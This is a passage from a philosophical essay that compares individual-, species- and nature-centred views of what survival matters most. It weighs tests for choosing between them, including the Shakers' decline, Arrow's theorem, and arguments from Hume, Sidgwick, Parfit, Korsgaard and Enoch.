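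This gives sensible answers, but it weakens the claim that nature comes first. If Callicott refuses to kill one human being to save a species of flower, the good of the biotic community is one value among several. He also needs to explain how strong an ecosystem's interest is. If a rainforest's survival is a stronger interest than one person's life, the second rule might still allow the killing Regan describes. Otherwise, Callicott has to explain why it is not stronger.

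### Whether people's dependence on nature settles the matter

A simpler argument for ranking nature first is that people cannot live without it, whereas it existed for billions of years before they did. Both claims are broadly true, but ranking nature first on that basis requires the same step from precondition to final goal that failed for individual survival. If people need forests to live, that shows only that forests are a means.

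The argument also leads to the wrong priorities. People depend heavily on soil bacteria and hardly at all on giant pandas, so anyone who defended nature only because people depend on it would have to put the bacteria first and could let the pandas die out. Few nature-centred writers would accept that, since most want to protect rare orchids and remote islands whose loss would not affect human food supplies.

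Nature also sometimes depends on people. A hay meadow full of wildflowers turns into scrub if nobody mows it, and the California condor would probably be extinct if people had not bred it in captivity. It would be strange to conclude that farmers matter more than the meadow because the meadow needs them. And if nature's priority came from our dependence on it, that priority would disappear once machines could make all our food, air and water. Someone who thinks destroying the last wild forest would still be wrong then has another reason for valuing it, and the discussion should be about that reason.

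People have a strong practical reason to avoid damaging whatever they cannot live without. This reason is enough to settle many decisions about fisheries, soil or the climate, because the three outlooks recommend the same thing.

### Whether species and ecosystems have ends

If survival is a goal, it helps to know what can have goals. A maple tree grows upwards to get sunlight, and it seems wrong to say that it grows to feed caterpillars. Basl's *A Trilemma for Teleological Individualism* examines the view that organisms have ends of their own but species and ecosystems do not, because they are mere collections of organisms. Many environmental philosophers hold this view because it lets them say that weedkiller harms weeds without having to say that ecosystems have a welfare.

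For this to work, an organism's ends must not depend on our choosing to see them, and must not come from somebody else's ends, as a corkscrew's do. Defenders usually say that natural selection gives organisms their ends, and that it acts on organisms but not on ecosystems. Basl argues that no theory of what selection acts on supports this restriction to organisms. If the level at which selection acts is a matter of convention, then so is the claim that only organisms have ends. If selection acts only on genes, neither organisms nor ecosystems seem to have ends. And if it acts at several levels, some groups of organisms may have ends as well.

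One could instead say that a thing has ends if its parts work together to keep it going. But Basl notes that supporters of this account accept that it can apply to groups. This is a serious problem for Ho, who holds that self-sustenance is the end of every living thing and that it requires no particular parts or shape. A honeybee colony keeps its young at about 35 degrees, replaces summer workers that live for only about six weeks, and can last for years. Ho says that several living things together are not alive, and that people who think otherwise are relying on an analogy with a single organism. But if a rabbit has an end because it sustains itself, Ho needs a further reason to deny that the colony has one.

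Okasha (2022) offers a more demanding test in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. Biologists often speak as if an organism were an agent trying to survive and reproduce. He thinks this makes sense only if the organism has "unity of purpose", which means that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal, its fitness. Most organisms come close, but there are exceptions. In some male fruit flies, genes on the X chromosome destroy the sperm that carry a Y, which helps those genes and harms the fly. An ant infected with a liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the fluke, which needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle, but the ant gains nothing.

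Okasha does not apply the test to species or ecosystems, but most of them would fairly clearly fail it. In an ecosystem, a wolf's teeth help it catch deer and a deer's legs help it escape from wolves, so their traits serve opposed ends. Members of the same species also compete with each other, as when a male lion kills cubs fathered by another male. A honeybee colony does much better, partly because workers eat eggs laid by other workers, which stops those eggs from competing with the queen's. Roughly speaking, then, only organisms and a few very close-knit groups pass the test.

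A forest that grows back after a fire may look as if it is trying to return to its old state. Okasha discusses attempts to define a goal-directed process as one that reaches the same endpoint from different starting points and despite disturbances. Such definitions have been hard to write without also including a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. He suspects that people may group goal-directed processes together mainly because they remind us of somebody pursuing an aim. If so, the forest's recovery is weak evidence that the forest has a goal.

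His test does not help Ho much either. The goal that unites an organism's traits is fitness, so the maple tree's goal includes making seeds as well as staying alive. Okasha also regards such goals as largely a way of speaking, though one that captures a real pattern in how organisms evolved. A honeybee that eats another worker's egg, for example, does not literally want anything. But a person can want a forest to last another thousand years, and can have good reasons to, even if the forest itself has no goals.

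## Tests for choosing between outlooks

Suppose a town council can build a hospital only by draining the last marsh in the district. One councillor makes each person's own survival basic, and she votes for the hospital because she has a weak heart. Another puts the survival of humanity first and is nearly indifferent, since humanity will survive either way. The third puts the marsh first and votes against the hospital. They agree about how many patients the hospital would save and how many birds would lose their nests, so more facts of that kind won't settle their disagreement. They need an independent criterion, a test for choosing between outlooks that does not presuppose any of them.

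### Consistency and simplicity

A view that both requires and forbids the same act can't guide anybody, so consistency is a fair test for all three councillors. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that egoism fails this test because if each person's own good is the only good thing, then many different things are each the only good thing, which is a contradiction. The individual outlook escapes this because it makes each living thing's survival basic for that thing. Two chess players can each want to win without contradicting each other, although they can't both win.

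The other two outlooks also pass if stated carefully, but so do many silly views. For example, someone could consistently hold that only the survival of people born on a Tuesday matters.

Simplicity is hard to use as a test because it isn't clear what to count. Each outlook has one basic value, so they tie if we count basic values. Ecosystems have no sharp edges, which may make the nature-centred outlook seem more complicated, but individuals can be hard to count too. One aspen grove in Utah has about 47,000 trunks growing from a single root system, and it isn't obvious whether that is one tree.

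In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) reports that the historian of science Thomas Kuhn found the same trouble in astronomy. Copernicus's system used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's, but predicting a planet's position took just as much work. Okasha suggests splitting simplicity into two criteria in such cases. That removes the ambiguity, but someone then has to decide how much each criterion matters.

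It is also unclear why a simpler outlook should be a better one. In statistics there is a good reason. Measurements contain errors, and a curve that bends to pass through every point fits the errors as well as the facts. Moral judgements probably contain errors too, so an ethical theory with a special rule for every case has probably copied some of them. This is a reason to distrust a theory with four hundred rules, but it does not help anyone choose between three outlooks with one basic value each. (The simplest view of all is that nothing matters.)

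### Fit with biological fact

Facts about nature can undermine an argument for an outlook without refuting the outlook itself. Lemmings don't throw themselves off cliffs to keep their species from running out of food, as people used to say, and selection would work against any lemming that was inclined to. A defense of the species outlook that relies on lemmings therefore fails. Similarly, salmon die after spawning, so nature doesn't always protect the individual, and a forest's recovery from fire is weak evidence that the forest has a goal. But a person can know that nature has no plan to keep humanity going and still think that humanity ought to continue.

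Turchin (1991), a contributor to Principia Cybernetica, accepts that goals follow logically only from other goals, never from knowledge. He thinks science can still guide ethics, because humans have an inborn "will for immortality" and the theory of evolution shows what is needed to fulfill it. Since this will is already a goal, the argument may persuade people who have it but gives no reason to anyone else.

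A stricter version of the test would require an outlook to favour whatever selection favours. None of the three would pass, because selection favours the spread of genes and none of them has that as its aim. This version also assumes that people should want what selection favours, which makes it a fourth outlook competing with the others.

### Breadth and considered judgements

The individual outlook settles who should get the lifeboat place but gives no reason to object to extinction by childlessness. The species outlook does give a reason to object to such an extinction but doesn't settle who should get the place, so neither outlook covers everything the other does. Okasha notes that comparisons of scope can fail in this way even in science, because one theory may explain some facts and its rival others.

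A count of cases would depend on who listed them, because a doctor's list would mostly be about patients and a forester's mostly about trees. It is also hard to say what counts as a gap. "It makes no difference who gets the place" is an answer, and it looks like a gap only to someone who already thinks that one person's life should matter.

Considered judgements are the ones people make when they are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain. Testing outlooks against these judgements weakens them much more than any of the earlier tests. Nearly everyone would save a human being before a rare wildflower, which counts against making nature's survival the only basic value. Nearly everyone would also be appalled by the epidemic that kills seven people in eight, which counts against the species outlook, since that outlook can accept it. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last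 man on Earth destroying every living thing he could before he died. Many people think he would be acting wrongly, even though no other human being is left to suffer for it. Someone who cares only about her own survival, or only about humanity's, has no reason to agree.

The third councillor may object that all the judges are human, which is like letting only hospital patients vote on the marsh. McShea (2023) makes a similar point in *Evolutionary Success*. He says that if black widow spiders, which sometimes eat their mates, could make value judgements and speak, they would disagree with us about how to treat a mate, and no principle would settle the dispute.

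This worry is fair, but the human judges are less biased than it suggests. They reject what the species outlook implies about the epidemic, and many of them blame Routley's last man for what he does to plants and animals. Since they sometimes judge against their own side, they deserve some trust. Still, people who grew up among foresters may judge the marsh differently from people who grew up beside a malarial swamp, and each group will think its own judgement is the considered one.

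### Whether an outlook's holders last

A defender of survival may prefer a test that does not depend on anyone's intuitions. People could live by their different outlooks, and the best outlook would be the one whose holders survived.

Principia Cybernetica's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Turchin and Cliff Joslyn wrote in 1989, comes close to applying this test to goals. They predict that some people will connect their nervous systems and merge into "super-beings", and they warn that if humanity chooses goals incompatible with this integration, it will reach an evolutionary dead end and die out. Their general principle is that "all that does not develop perishes". This is doubtful as biology, since horseshoe crabs have kept much the same shape for more than 200 million years. The manifesto also holds that individuals freely choose their own supreme goals. The principle is compatible with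 that freedom if it is only a practical warning that some choices won't last, but it then leaves open whether a goal that won't last is a worse goal.

The Shakers are a good test case. Ann Lee brought this Christian movement from England to America in 1774 with eight followers. Its members give up sex, own their property in common and confess their sins to one another. The magazine Commonweal puts their number at about 5,000 before the Civil War, 855 in 1900 and 92 in 1936. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026), Carpenter's death at 88 left Brother Arnold Hadd, Sister April Baxter, who joined in 2025, and a novice, Mac Imes.

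If an outlook is only as good as its record of survival, the Shakers were wrong about how to live. But celibacy cannot be the whole explanation for their decline, because they were just as celibate while they were growing. They relied on converts and took in orphans and the children of very poor families, though few of those children stayed as adults. Later, other orphanages opened, and stricter state laws took away the Shakers' right to adopt. Converts also became rarer, and the Shakers were reluctant to seek them out. If the state legislatures had voted differently, there might be more Shakers today with the same beliefs about God and sex, but it would be strange if a change in adoption law could make those beliefs truer.

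Catholic monks and nuns are celibate too, and their way of life has lasted more than fifteen centuries. So the same belief about sex has accompanied long survival in one church and near-extinction in another.

Even the number of Shakers depends on a religious dispute. The Los Angeles Times' 1988 article *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy* counted seven, all women who had signed the Shaker covenant. It left out the three men and one woman who had joined the community at Sabbathday Lake, Maine, in the previous ten years. The leaders of the other surviving village, at Canterbury, New Hampshire, had closed the membership and did not recognise the newcomers. By Canterbury's rule, nobody living at Sabbathday Lake today is a Shaker and the movement has already ended, while by Sabbathday Lake's rule it is still recruiting.

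The Shakers did not agree that their decline counted against them. Hadd told Commonweal that Shakerism was "not a matter of numbers", and that only a few people had ever been meant for it. For Eldress Bertha Lindsay of Canterbury, the decline confirmed the faith. She said in 1988 that Ann Lee had predicted a time when people could count the members on the fingers of two hands. A celibate movement was likely to shrink, and Canterbury's leaders helped the prediction come true by refusing new members. But she was right that low membership did not disprove a belief that had never promised large numbers.

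A community's membership numbers can refute a belief that makes a prediction about them. For example, a Shaker in 1840 who was certain that God would keep all the villages full was mistaken. The numbers are also useful to people who already want their community to last, because a group that has no children and does not look for converts will probably disappear.

Humanity would die out if everyone became a Shaker, but this counts against the Shakers only if humanity ought to continue, which is the claim of the species outlook. The councillor who cares about each person's own survival would not object on this ground.

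### Where the test becomes circular

Anyone who treats the survival of an outlook's holders as a sign that the outlook is right has to explain why their survival makes it more likely to be better. The obvious explanation, that survival is what matters, assumes an answer to the councillors' dispute about whether survival matters most, and whose survival.

A less obvious answer is that true beliefs help people last, so lasting is evidence of truth. This works for beliefs about which berries are poisonous, because people who get that wrong die. But astrology has lasted more than two thousand years. It is also hard to see how a mistake about final value would kill the person who made it. If friendship matters for its own sake, a hermit who doesn't realise this may still live to be ninety. Mistakes about final value would reliably shorten people's lives only if survival were the final value, so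 this answer is circular as well.

The reasoning also gives too much weight to force. Shakers are pacifists, which makes them easy to kill. If soldiers had killed all of them in 1850, that would not have shown that the soldiers were right about war.

People who accept the test still have to decide what has to last. Imagine three villages on identical islands. In the first, everybody looks after their own safety, and many find children too much trouble. In the second, people want above all to keep humanity going, so they have large families and clear land to feed them. In the third, people put the forest first and keep their numbers low.

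| What the villagers put first | Average lifespan | How long the village lasts | Forest left after 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own survival | 85 years | 300 years | 40% |
| Humanity's survival | 70 years | 2,000 years | 10% |
| The forest's survival | 75 years | 900 years | 90% |

Each village does best in the column it would pick based on its own outlook. The third village could even count its disappearance as a success if the forest spread over the ruins.

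### What counts as success

McShea, a biologist, similarly concludes that what counts as "success" depends on the standard used. Tennis fans might call Roger Federer successful because he won so often, or because he behaved well on court. Venus Williams was also successful in inspiring people of colour to take up the game, even when she was winning less. A historian could call the Shakers a failure because of their small numbers, or a success because the Metropolitan Museum of Art displays their work and people still sing "Simple Gifts".

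Following the political philosopher Robert McShea, he lists six places where people look for a standard of value: God, reason, nature, culture, the individual and human nature. He thinks these standards are incommensurate. A species that wipes out its competitors and leaves the planet with far fewer kinds of living thing may have succeeded by the standard of what evolution promotes and failed by the standard of what humans care about. He sees no way, even in principle, to decide whether it was "really" successful.

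Choosing nature's standard doesn't settle much either. McShea takes it to mean whatever the evolutionary process tends to promote, and biologists have proposed more than a dozen such things, including body size, intelligence, diversity and resistance to extinction. These can conflict, as when a species' complexity makes it prone to extinction. The answer also depends on the period and the group. Over the history of animals, the largest number of cell types in any animal has risen, but among vertebrates the number of skull bones has fallen. Similarly, someone judging the Shakers in 1840 would have reached a different verdict from someone judging them now.

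McShea also warns against changing standards partway through an argument. For example, a writer may call humanity successful because its population has grown for thousands of years, then count effective birth control as further proof of success. Both can be evidence of success only if the writer has switched from measuring population to measuring happiness.

McShea's own list is open to dispute. He rejects reason as a source of values in a single paragraph, because no value follows logically from facts, and he acknowledges that his arguments on this point are cursory. He then narrows the list to nature and human nature because his readers presumably want a stable standard that people can discover. He admits that there is no objective way to choose among the standards, so someone with a different purpose could choose differently. This undermines the persistence test, since persisting is only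 one way to succeed.

| Criterion | Effect on the three outlooks | Independent of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | All three pass if their holders state them carefully | Yes |
| Simplicity | Rules out none, and the order depends on what one counts | Yes, though it gives no guidance on what to count |
| Fit with biological fact | Removes some arguments for each outlook but rules out none | Yes, unless it requires people to want what selection favours |
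| Breadth of cases covered | Rules out none, since each leaves out different cases | Only if everyone agrees on the list of cases |
| Agreement with considered judgements | Counts against the strict version of all three | Partly, because all the judges are human |
| How well the outlook's holders persist | Depends on what has to last | No |

### The problem of the criterion

The councillors might now argue about the tests themselves. If one says that considered judgements should decide, another can ask how she knows this is the right test. The ancient Greek sceptics turned this question into a general problem, which Sextus Empiricus set out in about 200 AD. The first councillor can support her test with a second test, but the second needs a third, and so on without end. She can use the test to support itself, for example by saying that on reflection people judge considered judgements to be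 reliable, but this is circular. Or she can assume the test is right, in which case her opponent can assume something else.

Sextus recommended suspending judgement. He thought people could still live by following appearances and local customs, and would be calmer for it. That may suit a philosopher, but the council still has to decide whether to drain the marsh, and following local custom would mean doing what the town has always done.

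Coherentists accept a kind of circular justification, in which beliefs support one another without any of them coming first, as the entries in a crossword do. A word that fits its own clue and four crossing words is probably right, even though each crossing word was partly a guess. John Rawls used a similar method in ethics, called reflective equilibrium. He adjusted general principles to fit particular judgements, and corrected the judgements where a good principle conflicted with them, until the two agreed. The difficulty is that ethics, unlike a normal crossword, might have several solutions. A thoughtful egoist who revised his judgement about the man on the riverbank and a thoughtful ecologist who revised hers about the wildflower might both reach coherent views and still disagree.

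In a 1973 lecture, *The Problem of the Criterion*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished the question of what we know from the question of how we can tell whether we know it. Some philosophers begin with a method and accept only what it supports, but Chisholm began with particular cases. He knew that he had hands, and he would reject any method that implied he didn't know this. He admitted that this begs the question against a sceptic, but he thought every reply to the sceptic does.

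Using Chisholm's approach, the council could begin with a judgement such as "it would be wrong to kill someone to save a wildflower". Most people are much surer of this than of any theory about whose survival is basic, so it seems reasonable to give up the theory when the two conflict. But the council could also start from the judgement about Routley's last man, or from horror at the epidemic. Anyone who starts from all three has to reject the strict version of every outlook. A determined defender of one outlook can avoid this by denying the judgement that conflicts with it, and Chisholm's method gives no way to make him accept that judgement.

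### Combining several criteria

No single test decides between outlooks, but several together might. Scientists often choose between theories in this way. Kuhn named five criteria they share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that two scientists could agree on all five and still choose different theories, because one cared more about simplicity and the other about accuracy. Boyer Kassem (2026) explains in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* that Kuhn thought both choices could be equally rational.

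Okasha noticed that combining criteria is formally the same problem as combining votes. Each criterion ranks the options, as a voter ranks candidates, and some rule has to turn these rankings into an overall one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that three criteria rank the outlooks like this:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Individual | Species | Nature |
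| Considered judgements | Species | Nature | Individual |
| Breadth | Nature | Individual | Species |

If a majority of the tests decides, the individual outlook beats the species outlook because it ranks higher on both simplicity and breadth. The species outlook beats the nature-centred one by two tests to one, and the nature-centred outlook beats the individual one by the same margin. Each outlook loses to another, so there is no overall winner.

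A knockout competition would only hide the problem, because whoever sets the order of comparisons can choose the result. If the council compares the individual and species outlooks first, the individual outlook wins that round but then loses to the nature outlook. If it starts with species against nature, the individual outlook wins in the end, and if it starts with nature against the individual, the species outlook wins.

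Other rules have other faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered four conditions that a reasonable rule should meet. In terms of outlooks, they are:

- The rule gives an overall ranking whatever the separate rankings are.
- If every criterion puts one outlook above another, the rule does too.
- The order of any two outlooks depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion gets its way every time it prefers one outlook to another.

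Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four conditions when there are three or more options. Okasha contrasts this with Kuhn's problem. Kuhn thought there were too many reasonable ways to combine the criteria, whereas Arrow's theorem implies there are none.

One could give up the last condition and let considered judgements decide everything, with the other criteria only breaking ties. Okasha considers the similar proposal that scientists should always prefer the theory that best fits the data, and objects that real data contain errors. The same objection applies here, since people have made considered judgements in favour of slavery.

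One could also question the first condition. Voters may change their minds before the next election, but simplicity presumably ranks the same three outlooks in the same way every time, so perhaps a rule need not cope with every possible set of rankings. Okasha later defended his comparison with voting against two critics, Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga. Dropping the first condition would not help the council in any case if the rankings it actually has happen to form a cycle. (There is no evidence that they do. Most of the real criteria do not produce a clear ranking at all.)

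The economist Amartya Sen found a better escape. Arrow's rule uses only the order of the options, so a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. Suppose the council gives each outlook a score out of ten on each criterion, keeping the same orders as before:

| Outlook | Simplicity | Considered judgements | Breadth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Species | 5 | 9 | 4 | 18 |
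| Nature | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 |

Adding the scores removes the cycle, and the species outlook wins. But adding them makes sense only if a point for simplicity is worth as much as a point for breadth. Okasha explains that this escape requires some comparison between criteria as well as finer scoring within each one. If a councillor thinks breadth matters three times as much, the nature outlook wins with 28 points to the others' 26 and 24. If she gives simplicity triple weight instead, the individual outlook wins with 30 points to 28 and 24.

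Multiplying the scores requires less comparison between the criteria, because doubling every breadth score doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. Bayesian statisticians do this when they multiply how plausible a hypothesis was beforehand by how probable it makes the evidence. However, each scale must have a true zero for "twice as broad" to mean something. This is reasonable for probabilities, but it is much less clear what twice as much agreement with considered judgements would be. One could measure agreement as the share of cases in which an outlook agrees with most people, but the doctor and the forester would first have to agree on which cases to count.

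Kuhn's problem also arises here. Multiplying the scores gives the species outlook 180, nature 144 and the individual outlook 40. A councillor who thinks breadth deserves more weight can square the breadth scores before multiplying, and then nature scores highest with 864, followed by the species outlook with 720 and the individual outlook with 200. The scores don't determine whether she should square them, so the three councillors could agree on every number in the table and still vote differently about the marsh.

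## Whether reason or agency requires any particular final goal

The councillors' dispute would still have an answer if thinking clearly, or acting at all, committed everyone to the same final goal. The general argument's first premise, that a person has only one final goal, would be much stronger if philosophers had found such a commitment.

Two hypothetical sisters, Ruth and Nora, are each offered a year's work on a research ship in the Antarctic. Both know the job would raise their risk of dying that year by about one in a thousand. Ruth wants above all to stay alive, so she turns it down. Nora has wanted to see the ice since she was six, so she accepts. Both understand the risk, so if either is being irrational, it must be because of what she wants.

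The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will* (1739), denied that having a particular final goal could be a fault of reason. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. He argued that a belief can be false because it represents the world as being a certain way, but a passion, like being thirsty or over five feet tall, represents nothing and so can't conflict with the truth.

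Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Even then, he thought, the mistake is in the judgement. If Ruth refuses a job on a ship because she thinks it will pass through pirate waters, seeing the route on a map can change her mind. If she takes a herbal pill to live longer and trials show that it does nothing, she has a reason to stop. But once she has her facts right, reasoning can't show that she is wrong to care so much about living.

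Hume also had an explanation of why staying alive can seem like a demand of reason. He thought some passions are so calm that people hardly feel them and mistake them for conclusions of reasoning. He included "the love of life" among them, along with kindness to children. Ruth may feel no fear when she turns the job down and simply be sure that refusing is sensible. Hume would say she has a strong desire to live that she hasn't recognised as a desire.

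Later decision theorists added inconsistency to the list of faults. A man who prefers a flat to a cottage, a cottage to a houseboat and a houseboat to a flat might pay a small fee for each exchange and end up back in his original flat with less money. Neither sister has preferences like these, and the councillors can all state their outlooks consistently. If Hume is right, they can each use reasoning to see what their own outlook requires, but not to choose between outlooks. On that view, it isn't irrational for Ruth to put survival first or for Nora to board the ship.

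### Sidgwick's two rational aims

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought reason could establish more than Hume allowed, though not a single final goal. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he found it self-evident that a person should care about her whole life and not prefer a smaller pleasure now to a greater one later. He found it equally evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, but these principles can require different acts.

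If the man on the riverbank goes in, he loses four expected years of life. Suppose those years would be happy, and the child will certainly drown without him but will have 70 happy years if the rescue works. With a 90 per cent chance of success, going in gives the child 63 expected years. The rescue is clearly better for the general good, but staying on the bank is better for the man himself, unless guilt would ruin the years he kept. Sidgwick thought it rational to aim at the general good and also rational to aim at one's own, and he called this the dualism of practical reason.

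Sidgwick looked for an argument that would move an egoist. If the man says that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, he has to admit that the child's is too, and the child stands to gain much more. But he can avoid the argument by saying only that he ought to pursue his own happiness. Sidgwick saw no way to refute him, because the difference between one person and another is real and the man would be the one to drown.

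The conflict would disappear if God rewarded people who sacrificed themselves for others. Sidgwick thought that ethics alone couldn't establish this. (He also helped found the Society for Psychical Research, which investigated claims of life after death, but never found evidence there that satisfied him.)

Neither side of the dualism puts survival first. Sidgwick's prudent person wants a happy life, so she would refuse the extra months of nausea that Moen's patient could get. Ruth can appeal to prudence only if avoiding the ship is likely to make her life happier overall. Nora could also appeal to prudence if a year among icebergs would be worth the small risk.

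The British philosopher Derek Parfit answered Sidgwick in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that self-interest sits awkwardly between morality and present desires, because an egoist must care equally about all the times in her own life but need not care equally about all people. A stranger can ask why the boundary between people should matter so much if the distance between today and old age doesn't matter at all. Ruth will answer that she is the one who will be ninety. Parfit replied that being the same person over time consists largely of memories, intentions and other psychological connections, which weaken over the decades. If so, Ruth's concern for herself at ninety might reasonably weaken as well.

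In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit accepted part of Sidgwick's dualism. He argued that people often have sufficient reason to do either what is best for themselves and those close to them or what is best impartially, because the two kinds of reason are only roughly comparable. But he denied that any gain to oneself, however small, is enough to justify putting oneself first. A man who let a million people die to avoid a minute's discomfort would be acting against much stronger reasons. This limit is sensible, but it doesn't give everyone a single final goal. A person could have sufficient reason either to save her own life or to give it up for several strangers.

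In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer tried to rule out self-interest as a rival to impartial concern. They argued that natural selection would make self-interest seem rational to us whether or not it was, but wouldn't produce a belief in impartial concern for all, so we should trust that belief more. Their argument would count heavily against Ruth, since few attitudes are easier to explain by selection than wanting to live. Guy Kahane replied that selection also explains why we think pain is bad. If being explained by selection discredits a belief, impartial people may no longer know what they should promote for everyone.

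### Aims that come with acting

Another approach, the constitutive argument, tries to show that anyone who acts at all is thereby committed to a certain aim. Acting may have a built-in aim in the way that chess does. Anyone playing chess is trying to give checkmate, and someone who moves the pieces only to make a pretty pattern is doing something other than playing chess. In *Shmagency revisited*, Enoch (2011) attributes the growing popularity of constitutive arguments mostly to the philosophers Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman.

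For Velleman the aim is self-understanding. He imagines someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't think what he is doing there. The man stops until he remembers, because people who act want to do what makes sense to them. For Korsgaard the aim is to make oneself a unified agent. If a person's strongest impulse simply moves her, something has happened in her but she hasn't fully acted. She acts when she chooses on a principle that she can accept as a whole person. Berdini, in a doctoral thesis on Korsgaard, describes this as the view that self-constitution is the function of action.

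According to Korsgaard, we judge how good a thing is by the same standard that makes it the kind of thing it is. Part of what makes a building a house is that it gives shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad house. Berdini considers this double role of the standard the crucial normative step in Korsgaard's argument. If acting consists in making oneself into a unified agent, someone who acts on contradictory principles acts badly, whatever else she wants.

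Korsgaard also describes a giraffe as constantly making itself into a giraffe, since the leaves it eats become its own tissue. Someone who wanted to derive a commitment to survival could build on this comparison:

1. To act is to direct one's movements as a single agent.
2. Directing them in this way maintains oneself as an agent.
3. Anyone who does something is committed to the aim that makes it what it is.
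4. So everyone who acts is committed to maintaining herself as an agent.
5. Nobody can be an agent after she dies.
6. Therefore everyone who acts is committed to her own continued life.

If the sixth step is right, even someone trying to end her life commits herself to that life with every act. A test case is a woman with a terminal illness who decides, after months of thought, to end her life with a doctor's help in a country where the law allows it. She consults two specialists, talks to her children and doesn't change her mind during the waiting period. She understands what she is doing, as Velleman requires, and chooses on a principle she fully accepts, as Korsgaard requires.

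The argument goes wrong because it uses "maintaining oneself as an agent" in two senses. In the second step, it means staying unified while one acts, which the woman does until the end. In the fourth, it has to mean continuing to be an agent afterwards. Similarly, a singer must keep breathing until the song is over, but singing it doesn't commit her to singing another.

A person who uses her agency to destroy it does not contradict herself in the ordinary sense. Similarly, a man who spends the last of his savings uses money in a way that leaves him with none, and he may have planned this for years. Someone who objects that her act is a contradiction would have to show that agency, unlike money, is something nobody may use up. That may be true, but it is a moral claim that doesn't follow from the fact that people act.

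Korsgaard's own view doesn't favour survival in every case. She thinks people get many of their reasons from conceptions of themselves, such as being a mother or a loyal friend, and that betraying the deepest of these can be as bad as dying or worse. If the captured courier revealed her friends' names, she might stay alive but lose the identity that unified her as an agent. On this view, her need to preserve herself as an agent could give her a reason to die.

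Even a sound version of the argument would leave the sisters' choice open, because what everyone needs in order to act doesn't have to be what they act for. Nora might be committed to staying able to act and still accept a one-in-a-thousand risk to see the ice.

### Why anyone should be an agent

In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) asks why anyone should care about being an agent, even if Korsgaard is right about what acting involves. He imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly defines agency. When told that he isn't really acting unless he tries to unify himself, the shmagent says he is happy to do whatever he is doing instead. Similarly, chess players have to aim at checkmate, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess. The reason has to come from somewhere else, such as enjoying the game.

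The usual reply is that nobody can step outside agency the way they can step outside chess, because asking whether to be an agent already means looking for reasons, which is something agents do. Enoch doesn't think this is enough, because if kidnappers forced a man to play chess for the rest of his life, he would still need a reason to care about winning.

Other philosophers think the question is less damaging than it seems. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that both sides misunderstand where the authority of agency's standard comes from, and that tracing it to the inescapability of agency is part of the problem. Paakkunainen argues in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) that agency could give agents reasons even if there were no further reason to be an agent. This seems right in general. For example, a woman may have had no particular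 reason to become a parent, but once she has a baby, she has many reasons to feed it.

Neither the usual reply nor Paakkunainen's helps someone who wants to derive survival from agency. An agent's reasons for acting well while she is an agent needn't include a reason to remain one, just as a parent's reasons to feed her baby don't include a reason to have another. Saying that agency is inescapable doesn't help either, because an agent can escape it by dying, and the terminally ill woman is considering whether to do so. Korsgaard may be able to treat the question "Why be an agent?" as confused or idle, but it is the main question for the survival version, and anyone who answers it has to say what would be good about the woman's remaining months.

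### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit thought Hume was wrong at a more basic level, because some desires are irrational even when the person knows all the facts. His example in *Reasons and Persons* is a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he is indifferent to anything he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it. Parfit found this preference irrational because the day of the week doesn't affect how bad the pain is.

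If he is right, there are facts about what people have reason to want that don't depend on what they do want. Philosophers who believe in such facts are realists about reasons. For a realist, one of the sisters could be wrong even if neither could ever be convinced of it, though both might have sufficient reason for their choices.

The example counts against the crude version of the survival claim, in which an agent wants only to be alive on some chosen date. A woman who cared intensely about being alive on 1 January 2060 but didn't mind dying the next day would be treating one day as special for no evident reason. Ruth avoids this if she cares about all her future years. But if agony gives everyone a reason to avoid it, as Parfit thought, that explains why Moen's prisoner should choose the injection, and survival isn't the only thing that matters in itself.

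*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), by the American philosopher Sharon Street, defends the man who is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. Street holds that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values and the facts, so people can be mistaken about their reasons. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) retell her example of Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else but sees no reason to buy a calculator. On Street's view, Ann does have a reason to buy one, because it would help her count, but nothing outside her own values gives her a reason to stop counting grass.

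According to Chappell, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street considers two ways to fill in Parfit's story. The man's preferences may change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he desperately wants to cancel the operation he arranged. His earlier and later selves then work against each other, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. Or his preferences may stay the same, in which case he doesn't mind the pain even while he has it. Street calls this second man Indy and thinks he looks much less irrational once we imagine him in detail, perhaps as someone like a Buddhist monk who walks calmly over hot coals.

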